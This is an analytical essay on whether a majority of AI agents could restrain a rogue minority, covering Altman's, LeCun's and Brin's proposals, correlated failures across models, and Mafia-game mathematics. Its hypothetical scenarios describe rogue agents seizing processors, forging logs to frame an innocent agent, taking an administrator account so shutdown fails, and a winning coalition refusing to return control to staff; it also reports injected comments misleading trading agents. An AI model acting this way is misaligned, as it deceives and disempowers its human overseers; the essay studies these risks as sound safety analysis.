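# Whether a Majority of AI Systems Can Keep a Rogue Minority in Check

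## What it would mean for a majority of AIs to check a minority

Companies increasingly run many AI systems on shared networks, with some freedom to act on their own. Some researchers and executives hope that the well-behaved systems would restrain any that turned against their instructions. People hold a similar view of human society, where most people obey the law most of the time and together can contain those who break it. Whether the same would hold among AI systems depends on several separate conditions.

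Suppose one hundred AI agents share a company's network. Each has its own job, such as answering customers, testing code or keeping the accounts, and a share of the company's computing resources. One night, when no engineer is awake, five of the agents begin to take more than their share. They start extra copies of themselves, push other agents' jobs to the back of the queue and alter the records that would show who did it.

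If five of a company's hundred AI agents go rogue and take over some of its processors, some of the other ninety-five must first notice that jobs are running slowly and trace the cause to those five, when it could as well be a busy night. They then have to convince the rest, who can't rely on the accusation alone because any of the five could make the same one against an innocent agent. The ninety-five also have to act together. If forty of them cut the five off and the others keep accepting their requests, the five still have a way in. All this takes time and computing power that the agents need for their own jobs, and the response has to work against opponents with a head start and perhaps an administrator's password. If it works, the ninety-five will hold the processors that the five had taken and a tested method of shutting agents down, and the company's staff will want control of both.

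### The terms

A *rogue system* is an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users have not authorised, against the rules they gave it. The five agents qualify if nobody asked them to collect processors and their rules forbade it. An agent that brings down the network by mistake is not rogue. An agent that carries out a criminal's order is not rogue either, because its user wanted what it did, though people who talk about "bad AIs" often group such agents with rogue ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a narrower sense in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where rogue behaviour means seeking to gain and keep power in problematic and unintended ways.

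An *agent* is one running AI system, *instances* are copies of one model, and a *model family* is a set of models with shared training. The hundred agents might be instances of a single model or might come from ten families, and a head count doesn't distinguish these cases. Carlsmith counts each copy of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) as a separate AI, though he grants that this may lead to odd results. He adds that copies are highly correlated in their alignment, meaning whether their aims fit what people intend. But copies would not necessarily act as a team. They could share a long-term goal, or each could want power for itself, as clones of an egoist would.

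"Majority" can also mean two things. A *majority by count* is more than half of the agents, which the ninety-five have from the start. A *majority by power* is more than half of the resources and capability that decide a conflict. If the five have taken most of the processors and the only administrator account, they may hold the majority by power despite being outnumbered.

To *check* another system is to prevent, stop or deter its harmful action. Noticing the action is not enough. Prevention and stopping need little explanation, but deterrence works through the rogue's own calculations, and Carlsmith's account of when going rogue pays gives a way to see how. An AI that plans compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. What counts is how likely success looks, how much the AI values the prize, how much it dislikes the things it would have to do to get there, how much it dislikes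 failing, and how content it is with behaving. His example is an employee who thinks of stealing about $10 million from her company, with roughly even odds of getting away with it. Carlsmith gives no formula, but with *p* as the chance of success his comparison comes to this: going rogue pays when

*p* × (value of the prize − cost of the path) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of failure) > value of behaving.

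Suppose, with invented numbers, that successfully going rogue is worth 10 to an agent, net of what it gives up along the way, that failure means a loss of 4, and that good behaviour is worth 2. At even odds, the expected value of going rogue is 5 − 2 = 3, which is more than 2, so the agent has reason to do it. If watchful peers cut the odds of success to 40 per cent, the expected value falls to 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, and the agent does better by behaving well. Peers could instead leave the odds at even and raise the loss from failure to 7, which lowers the expected value to 1.5. But if the agent is nearly sure of success, the threat of punishment has almost no effect. The calculation also assumes an agent that plans and weighs outcomes. If an agent misbehaves because of a quirk of training rather than a plan, its peers can only block or stop it.

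A *coalition* is a group of agents that coordinate their actions toward a shared aim. *Defection* means breaking a group's cooperative rule for one's own gain, and a *sanction* is a penalty that group members impose on a defector, such as a fine, exclusion or shutdown. A *self-enforcing arrangement* is one that members keep without an outside enforcer, because no member or group of members gains by breaking it. Suppose the ninety-five agree that each will give two per cent of its computing power to shared monitoring. If any agent does better by keeping its two per cent while still being protected by the others' contributions, the agreement is not self-enforcing. It could become self-enforcing if the others reliably cut off agents that fail to contribute, and if each member did better by helping to cut them off than by not helping.

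### Peers, human overseers and a single policeman

Under human oversight, engineers read the logs, withdraw an agent's access or switch off the machine. They may use AI systems to help them watch, but people decide what to do and have the means to do it. In a check by peers, other agents do the restraining, and the arrangement has to work even when no person is quick enough or well enough informed to step in. Many proposals mix the two. For example, one agent may report another and leave the sanction to people, so that agents detect the problem but restraint still depends on human power. This report examines the more demanding idea that the agents could contain the rogues themselves.

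It also differs from a world in which one dominant AI polices the rest. In that world, keeping rogues in check depends on the dominant AI's strength, and the number of well-behaved agents hardly matters. If the dominant AI itself goes rogue, nobody is left to check it. Writers on AI risk call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. Majority control can turn into this kind of dominance over time, because a coalition that beats every rogue it meets may end up as one bloc with decisive power. Dan Hendrycks's proposed "AI Leviathan" is a coalition meant to restrain its members in something like this way. Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to avoid a single superintelligent agent with a decisive advantage, but says that this optimism depends on the labour of other powerful AIs, at the same company and at its rivals.

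### The argument in five premises

The hope can be put as an argument:

1. Rogue systems are a minority.
2. The other systems can identify the rogues and agree on a response.
3. They are willing to act.
4. Together they are strong enough to succeed.
5. Their coalition lasts and serves humans.

Therefore the majority will keep the rogue minority in check, to the benefit of humans.

Premise 1 refers to a majority by count, while premise 4 refers to a majority by power. Much of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from conflating the two, since ninety-five AIs seem sure to defeat five if we don't consider what the five control.

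The network of a hundred agents shows what happens when one premise fails and the others hold. One such premise is that the rogues are outnumbered. Suppose all the agents are instances of one model, whose training left a flaw that appears only when processors run short. When a shortage hits the whole network, sixty agents start grabbing processors. The other forty may be honest and alert, but they are now the minority, and any rule that lets a majority expel a member now lets the rogues vote them off the network.

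Now suppose only five agents go rogue, but one of them forges a log that blames agent 31. Thirty agents believe the forgery, thirty believe the true record, and thirty-five wait for better evidence. Meanwhile, the five keep taking processors. Even if the other agents agreed on the culprits, they could still disagree about whether to cut the five off at once and lose a day's orders, or wait until a person wakes up.

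Even perfect knowledge of what the five were doing would not help if none of the ninety-five acted. Each is responsible for its own tasks and falls behind on them if it spends an hour fighting the five. If others do the fighting, it gets the same protection without falling behind, so each has a reason to leave the job to someone else. Good behaviour can also be an obstacle, because a carefully trained agent may have instructions never to touch another agent's processes, and following them would keep it from intervening while the five took over the network.

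A majority may have the will and knowledge to stop a minority but lack the power. If the five rogue AIs seize the administrator account in the first minute, the machine will no longer accept shutdown commands, even if the other ninety-five all send the correct one.

Lastly, suppose the ninety-five agents win. The staff then ask for control of the network, and the agents reply that it is safer with them. Or the coalition breaks up. Twenty agents that did most of the fighting claim the recovered processors as a reward, the others object, and a second struggle begins with a larger minority than the first. In both versions the majority checked the minority, but the humans are no better off as a result.

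If one of these premises fails, disaster doesn't necessarily follow. The five rogue AIs might be incompetent, or an engineer might wake up and shut them down. But the majority would no longer be a reason to expect safety. The argument needs all five premises to be true, so fair confidence in each leaves much less confidence in the whole. To use invented figures, someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the figure would be about 59 per cent. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because the premises affect one another. Agents with the same training may find it easy to understand each other and agree, which supports the second premise, but they are also more likely to go wrong together, which weakens the first.

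### Where the idea comes from

Sam Altman, one of the founders of OpenAI, gave an early version of the argument. The electronics magazine Elektor quotes him from an interview, probably Steven Levy's with the founders when OpenAI launched in December 2015, which *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (pbokelly, 2015) excerpted that month. Altman reasoned that most humans are good and can collectively contain the bad ones. He likewise expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors", and he thought this far more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. His argument contains premises 1 and 4 and bases both on the comparison with people. In the same interview, Elon Musk pictured AI as an extension of each person, so the majority the founders had in mind was largely people equipped with AI. The argument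 is harder to make for autonomous agents that might themselves turn rogue.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, has argued along similar lines for about a decade. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun suggested building a narrow AI solely to destroy a malevolent general one, though he marked the post as not really serious. He made the argument in earnest in 2019, in a public exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that The Next Web (2019) reported that October. Russell argued that even a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee could have reason to resist being switched off. In one reply, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that a second machine built solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one would win every time, given similar computing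 resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun's claim is about a contest between two machines, so the number of AIs on each side plays no part in it. It also depends heavily on the two having equal computing resources. The five agents on the network began by seizing computing resources, and a rogue that does so first removes the equality the specialised defender relies on. LeCun's "always" is a general rule about machines that he did not test against a superintelligent opponent, and nobody could have done so.

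By January 2024, when he spoke to TIME, LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, had moved from describing a duel to describing something closer to a police force. He said that if a badly behaved AI appeared, whether through poor design or on purpose, smarter, good AIs would take it down, as police and armies do. He called this "my good AI against your bad AI". The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere, though their police have a legal monopoly on force in most places. His answer does not quite meet the objection, because an armed citizen in the United States still faces a far stronger state, and the interviewer doubted that the good AIs would have any such advantage.

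LeCun's argument for premise 4 is based on speed. He wants models released openly so that progress is as fast as possible and the "bad guys" always trail behind. This depends on a lasting lead in capability, and it would fail if a rogue appeared among the most advanced systems. He thinks that unlikely. In the same interview, he said that intelligence brings no wish to dominate and that AI systems will pursue the goals people set for them, so his argument relies on a confident view of premise 1.

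David Brin, a physicist by training and a science-fiction author, worked out the most detailed version. It appeared in WIRED as *Give Every AI a Soul*, which he called a concise version of his view in a blog post of July 7, 2023, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023). Brin reads human history as showing that the only way to curb the powerful has been to make them compete and hold each other to account, as rival lawyers and companies do. He sees three common pictures of future AI: systems controlled by a few large institutions, systems that copy themselves endlessly across the internet, and a single merged super-mind. He argues that none of them would allow such accountability. He wants separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength, with incentives to detect and denounce one another's misdeeds.

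Under Brin's scheme, every AI above some level of ability would keep a "Soul Kernel" in one specific piece of hardware, though the rest of its operations could run anywhere. A customer or a rival AI could query the kernel to learn whether a trusted, identifiable system was behind a given process. Weaker systems would need a stronger one to vouch for them. People, institutions and friendly AIs would refuse to do business with any system that failed the query, and Brin expects this refusal to spread faster than a parliament can pass a law. An AI that blew the whistle on a real danger would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin repeated the core of the plan in Reason (2024), under the heading "Get AIs competing with each other", and has since developed it in a book, *AiLIEN MINDS*.

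The parts of Brin's proposal match the premises fairly well. Identities make offenders identifiable, rewards make other AIs willing to act, and rough equality is meant to let the others outweigh any single offender. Brin includes a physical anchor because he expects AIs to eventually forge purely digital identities, and possibly to break the blockchain ledgers that others have suggested for securing them. He does not specify the trial procedure. He mainly hopes that the arrangement will last because very intelligent systems will see that it is in their own interest, and he admits that he does not know whether it will work.

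Altman and LeCun count on most AIs being good, while Brin counts on rivalry between them. His AIs would denounce each other even if none of them cared about people, as long as they were rewarded for it. His scheme therefore depends less on successful training and more on the rewards of memory and processors, which people must remain able to hand out.

Developers have lately become more doubtful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, Anthropic head Dario Amodei considers the objection that a balance of power among many AIs would address his worries, and rejects it as insufficient. He writes that humans vary enormously, while AI companies broadly share training and alignment methods that "may fail in a correlated way". Training costs so much that all systems might even derive from a handful of base models. And a small misaligned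 fraction could use technologies in which attack is easier than defence, so good AIs would not always be able to protect people. His first two points concern premise 1 and the third concerns premise 4. He presents all three as possibilities, and adds that the balance between humans has not always held either. Amodei runs a company that sells AI systems and also campaigns for their regulation, so he has interests on more than one side of the question.

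Carlsmith worries that if people use powerful and potentially dangerous AIs to check another AI, the checkers may team up against the people they serve. The checkers may also stop taking instructions independently of one another. For example, company A's model could go rogue, and when people turn to company B's model for help, it could go rogue too, for separate reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, arguing that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude. They compare the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by paying them from a treasure chest to inform on each other. They say this would last only until the sociopaths could take the chest. In Brin's plan, the extra memory and processing power offered to whistle-blowers correspond to the treasure, and he disagrees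 with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether rivalry among the AIs would keep any of them from seizing those resources.

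## Whether rogue systems would be a minority

The idea that most AI systems could keep rogue ones in check assumes that rogue systems would be a minority. Nobody has measured how likely an advanced AI system is to go rogue, so arguments about this assumption rely on made-up figures. Even a correct figure would not be enough without knowing whether systems go rogue independently or together. If each of many systems has a ten per cent chance of going rogue independently, the rogue ones will probably be a minority, but if the systems all go rogue together or not at all, there is a ten per cent chance that every system is rogue.

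### The ten-percent thought experiment

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely it is that a single superintelligence, rather than several, will shape the future. They suppose that each new artificial general intelligence has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, the chance that it is on humanity's side is ten per cent. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, because over many independent draws the share of an outcome settles near its probability (the law of large numbers). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with many systems, some of which would almost certainly be their advocates, than with a single system that has a one in ten chance of being aligned.

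Aligned systems are heavily outnumbered in this thought experiment, so it can't support the claim that rogues would be a minority. Not every misaligned system is rogue, since some may find it in their interest to follow the rules, but the draft is about systems that seek power. With nine in ten of those systems misaligned, a larger population makes an aligned majority less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely instead on a "critical mass" of aligned systems, but don't say how large it must be. They add that people might keep some influence even without that critical mass by joining a coalition, as small states do.

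Protection by a tenth of the population would have to come from bargaining, or from the other nine tenths being divided among themselves. That is a different hope from the one that a law-abiding majority will police a few offenders, and it has its own danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AIs could kill people as bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough, the single gamble might be safer. (Most of their draft models how long attacks and defences take, which has little to do with head counts.)

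The thought experiment also assumes that whether one system is rogue is independent of whether the others are. Without that assumption, the law of large numbers does not guarantee that the share of rogue systems stays near ten per cent.

### Three populations with the same risk

Suppose now that the ten per cent is the chance of going rogue, which is far more favourable to the majority argument. With 101 agents that go rogue independently, a rogue majority needs at least 51 of them. The binomial formula gives the chance as

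Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴,

or roughly one in a trillion trillion. About ten agents would go rogue, give or take three. (The same sum gives the chance of an aligned majority among 101 systems in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's version.)

Suppose instead that the agents belong to five model families of equal size, and that all members of a family go rogue or none do. Three families now make a majority. The chance that three or more fail is

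10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. It makes no difference whether a family has twenty members or twenty million.

If one family supplies sixty per cent of all agents, the chance of a rogue majority is the chance that this family goes rogue, which is ten per cent. The other families together supply only forty per cent, so they can't outvote it or form a rogue majority without it. Adding agents in the same proportions doesn't lower the chance.

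The expected share of rogues is ten per cent in all these populations, and only the spread around it differs. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula that covers everything between full independence and identical behaviour. If *N* agents each vary with variance σ², and any two of them correlate at ρ on average, the variance of the group's average is

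(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance divided by *N* but doesn't change ρσ². If each agent has a ten per cent chance of going rogue, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 101 independent agents, the share of rogues typically differs from ten per cent by about 3 percentage points. If the correlation ρ between any two agents is 0.25, the typical difference is about 15 points, and it would still be about 15 points with a million agents.

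Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw disables many parts together, as when a flood knocks out two backup generators in the same basement. Five equal families of AI systems can also share a flaw. Suppose there is a two per cent chance of a flaw that makes all five go rogue at once, and the separate risks are a little lower, so that each family still has a ten per cent chance of going rogue overall. The chance of a rogue majority is then about 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent if the families fail independently, and most of it comes from the shared flaw.

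### What makes systems fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, and therefore the same flaws. They still don't behave identically, because a language model picks its words partly at random and each copy sees different material. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the shared errors from the random variation using Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses that may be wrong by several powers of ten. Within one run, the deviations of a model's copies from that model's own average hardly correlated (between −0.01 and 0.03). Such random deviations cancel out in a large group, but the model's average error on a question remains however many copies answer. Copies that shared a prompt version also shared its effect on their answers, which raised the correlation to 0.65 for one model. Copies with the same standing instructions may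 therefore be less independent than their separate jobs suggest.

Different companies' models also have much in common, which is one reason Amodei has doubts about a balance of power among AIs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, gives some of the reasons for this similarity. Companies train on overlapping public text, adapt common base models or distil them (train one model on another's outputs), and judge the results with the same tests. A fault in a widely used data set, or a habit that the common tests reward, could therefore appear in models from different companies.

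A single message can also mislead many systems that would otherwise do well. Ross and colleagues tested this in simulated markets for one asset, whose true value they controlled. Each market had copies of one language model, and some also included traders that bought and sold at random. When the models read neutral commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the true value. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in every round, claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets without random traders, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders.

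None of these agents had gone rogue. They believed what they read or followed instructions in it, and the damage grew with the number of agents because they all read the same thing. The experiment was small, with three repeats per setting, and it didn't mix the three models in one market. But the same comments misled all three models, so they would probably have misled a mixture too.

Systems with no training in common can still have the same incentive to go rogue. If the monitoring on a network breaks down, the chance of success in Carlsmith's comparison rises for every agent at once, and all those close to the point where going rogue becomes the better option cross it together. Near-identical agents, like those involved in the attack of July 2026, would be close to that point at the same time. A low rate of misbehaviour in ordinary weeks is therefore weak evidence of how many systems would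 go rogue when monitoring fails.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared failure mostly on tests with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. Two good models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for random choice.

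A shared company or architecture (the basic design of the network) raised the rate, but only by about seven or eight percentage points on the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In one unusual case on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. They also point out a weakness in their measure, which treats all wrong answers as equally plausible. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and good models may choose those without sharing any deeper flaw.

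Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that also takes account of how much probability a model gives to each option. Their score for two models is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of zero means that the two agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The score rose with accuracy on both of the test collections they used, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. They also had nine models mark the work of others. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers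 allowed for accuracy, which is awkward for a plan in which AIs look for each other's faults.

Those models are old now, but studies from 2026 suggest the same thing. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their behaviour that the gap between price and value did not explain. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest company effect. The 15 small models in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* showed no clear family effect either, though their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

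Altman's version of the argument drew on human society, but AI models from rival companies appear to vary less than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies made 568 forecasts, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters.

For a majority, it also matters how often many models fail at once, and correlations between pairs don't determine that. If three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, all three might be wrong together on an eighth of the questions, on a quarter of them, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and tests 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard statistical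 model that used only the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and the models may have failed because the problems were hard rather than because they share a flaw. Still, the prediction was too low, so anyone who estimates the risk of joint failure from pairs may underestimate it.

A majority of models can also outvote the ones that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's score of 90.5 per cent.

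### Whether diversity can be designed in

A defender of the majority argument can reply that people decide which models to run and should choose different ones. A company with a hundred agents could draw them from several families and give them separate instructions and sources of information. This helps, but less than it would if the families failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites experiments by Ron and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated but improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

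Company names are a poor guide to that choice. Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how far a compression program could shorten two models' answers when it handled them together. If one text helps the program compress the other, the two have patterns in common. They removed the part of this measure that came only from which characters the models used, then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. The most dissimilar pairs scored 0.086 on shared failure beyond chance, about half the 0.167 scored by the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing about shared failure. Even the most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than chance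 would explain, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group selected in this way is more reliable as a whole.

Variety also has a drawback for the majority argument, because it raises the chance that at least one family goes rogue. With a single family and a 10 per cent risk, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong. With five independent families, each with the same risk, the chance that at least one goes rogue is 41 per cent, and with ten it is 65 per cent. Diversity thus replaces a rare total failure with more frequent partial ones. With five equal families, each partial failure would involve at least a fifth of all agents, a far larger minority than the five in a hundred on the company's network. Diversity is therefore worthwhile only if the loyal families can contain a rogue one.

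By market share, AI systems are more varied than they were in 2023. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The market therefore moved from something like the population with one dominant family to something like the one with five equal families, although the four largest firms still held 81 per cent of it.

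Use of open models, which anyone can download and run, has also become less concentrated. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of the open-model text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. According to *State of AI* (2026), no single open model now accounts for more than a quarter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise found falling concentration in downloads from Hugging Face. But many open models are adaptations of a few others, so counting models by name overstates how many were developed independently.

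Spending by large companies looks more concentrated. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives, and its *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of spending on models. That is close to the 60 per cent of a dominant family, though the executives expected the share to fall. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* calls the market an oligopoly and notes that Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. Spending is also a rough proxy for the number of agents, because prices differ. The software company Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* reports that Anthropic had the largest share of spending on Vercel's gateway in 2026, while Google had the largest volume.

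For a hundred agents on one network, the variety of models within that network matters more than the variety in the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used OpenRouter data up to April 2026 and found that only 35.8 per cent of applications used two or more models in the latest month. Some of the single-model applications may also use models outside OpenRouter, and heavy users draw on many more: Vercel reports that its high-volume workloads use over 30 models on average. Still, a typical operator seems to run one model, so if that model went rogue, the network would have no majority from other families to keep it in check.

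Operators have little reason to change this by themselves. As Ross and colleagues observe, each operator gains by picking the most capable model available, while everyone shares the benefit of a more varied population. If the most capable models also make the most similar mistakes, even operators that choose different suppliers may get less independence than they expect.

### From wrong answers to wrong aims

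These studies counted mistakes and similar choices, not rogue acts, and a rogue system need not be mistaken about anything. The five agents that seize processors are not mistaken about who owns them. Two models may both misread a point of Colombian law because one wrong option looks convincing, without either seeking power. Some shared errors may also come from faulty answer keys. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5 per cent of the items as possibly having a wrong key, though removing them changed the result little. Conversely, two models could miss entirely different questions and still have the same harmful aim if their developers rewarded the same harmful behaviour.

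Shared mistakes are still some evidence about aims. They show that training at separate companies can give models the same traits, including unintended ones, and a rogue aim would be another unintended trait. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. This training shapes much of a model's behavior, so developers who use similar methods could produce models with similar faults in behavior. Ross and colleagues suggest this kind of training as one possible source of the similarity they measured, but they did not test it.

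Shared training methods could also make most systems reliable at the same time. In the simulated market, when the information was accurate, more AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. If training works equally well everywhere, rogues may be very rare for years, which would look like strong support for the first premise. But rogues could be just as rare if all the systems had a flaw that no situation had yet exposed.

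A direct test would place models from many developers in the same situations, give them something to gain by breaking the rules, and record which models broke them in each situation. The useful figure would be how often more than half of the models broke the rules in the same situation, rather than the average rate. The test would need to include rare and extreme situations as well as ordinary ones, and its designers would have to think of any situation that would lead every model to break the rules before the models encountered it in use.

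## How a group identifies rogue members and decides together

A rogue minority has the advantage of knowing its own members. The five rogue agents on the company's network can coordinate from the start, while each of the other ninety-five has ninety-nine suspects. Mathematicians have studied this imbalance using a party game.

### Hidden rogues and the game of Mafia

In the game Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players secretly form a mafia and know one another, while everyone else knows only their own role. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) models the game mathematically. By day, all players talk and then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game and reveals whether they were in the mafia. By night, the mafia secretly removes one honest player. Each side wins by eliminating the other. On the company's network, a day vote would be a joint decision to shut an agent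 down, and a night move would be the five rogues disabling one of the other agents.

If the honest players have no other information, no strategy beats expelling someone at random. The mafia can follow any cleverer voting rule as well as anyone else, so its members look honest until they control the vote. To keep the choice random, all players announce a number at the same moment, add the numbers up, divide by the number of players and use the remainder to pick who leaves. The result is random as long as at least one honest player chose a number at random.

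Random expulsion sounds fair to both sides, but it isn't. Each night an honest player leaves for certain, while each day's vote hits a mafia member only with probability *M*/*R*, where *M* is the number of mafia members and *R* the number of players left. Braverman and colleagues showed that the quantity

*M*(*M* − 1)/*R*

stays the same on average from one round to the next. When the group has shrunk to a hundredth of its size, the mafia has therefore shrunk only to about a tenth. If a mafia of 1,000 starts among 10,000 players, it will have about 200 members when 400 players remain, and it can then take over the vote. A mafia of 100 would reach half of the group only when about four players remained, and luck would decide the game. Hence the two sides are about evenly matched when the mafia is roughly as large as the square root of the population.

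Among 10,000 agents, the mafia needs fewer than 100 members, the square root of the population, for an even chance of winning. Braverman and colleagues fitted 0.643√*R* to their simulations, which gives 64. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, derived an exact formula, which gives 67, and a simpler approximation, which gives 63. All three figures are below one per cent of the population. With 100 members, the mafia would win more than two games in three. With 10,001 players, the exact formula gives the mafia an even chance with only about 50 members, because the extra honest player adds a suspect without adding a day on which to vote.

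By Migdał's formula, the five rogues among the hundred agents on the company's network have about a 39 per cent chance of winning. That is far higher than their share of the group would suggest, but the model strongly favours them by assuming that they disable an agent every night and never give themselves away. Migdał notes that players in real games learn something from how the others behave, and agents on a network leave logs that could provide similar evidence.

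The balance also depends on how often each side acts. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if the uninformed side acts in a fraction α of the rounds, the two sides are evenly matched when the informed group has about *R*^α members, where *R* is the total number of players. In ordinary Mafia, α is a half, which gives the square root. If honest agents could hold two votes for every strike by the rogues, the balance among 10,000 agents would move to roughly 460 rogues. Yao (2008) reported a proof of a conjecture of this kind in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*.

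### What one reliable detective changes

Many versions of Mafia include a detective, an honest player who learns the true role of one other player each night. Braverman and colleagues proved that with even a single detective, the mafia must make up a fixed share of the players to keep a real chance of winning. In a large group, a mafia numbering about the square root of all players then has almost no chance.

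The detective helps the group most by telling some honest players whom they can trust. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues analysed, the detective quietly collects the names of honest players for a while, then sends each of them the list in encrypted form and asks the group to vote the detective out. The expulsion reveals the detective's role, so the people on the list know that it is genuine. They now know one another, as the mafia does, and can secretly agree on whom to expel from outside the list. A detective who instead exposed mafia members one by one would survive, on average, for a number of rounds equal to about a quarter of the number of players, and would have checked about half of the mafia by then. If the mafia was large, the other half would still be well above the square root of the number of players and would win after the detective's death.

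The proof covers any mafia smaller than one forty-ninth of the population, or about 204 of 10,000. Below that share, the honest side keeps some chance of winning however large the group is, and its chance approaches certainty as the share shrinks. Without a detective, a mafia of 204 would win more than nine games in ten. The proof stops working at one forty-ninth, but nobody has shown that the two sides are evenly matched there, and the honest side might do well against a larger mafia. With many reliable detectives, the honest side can beat any mafia smaller than half the population with high probability.

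Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, found the best possible play for a game with one mafia member and one detective. It uses cryptography that lets all players publish messages at once without showing who wrote which. The detective publishes an anonymous message with a signature that only the detective can use again. The lone mafia member must then pose either as an ordinary player or as a second detective. If two detectives appear, everyone else is certainly honest, and the group can expel one claimant and then the other. In a game with 100 players, the detective cuts the mafia member's chance from about 16 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, if Brand's conjecture for large groups holds at that size. (Brand's mafia wins as soon as the honest players lose their majority, so the odds differ somewhat from Migdał's.)

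With two mafia members, one can pose as an ordinary player while the other poses as the detective, so the trick no longer clears anyone. The best strategy for that case is still an open problem. The five rogue agents could split up the same way, with two issuing false reports as auditors while the other three kept quiet.

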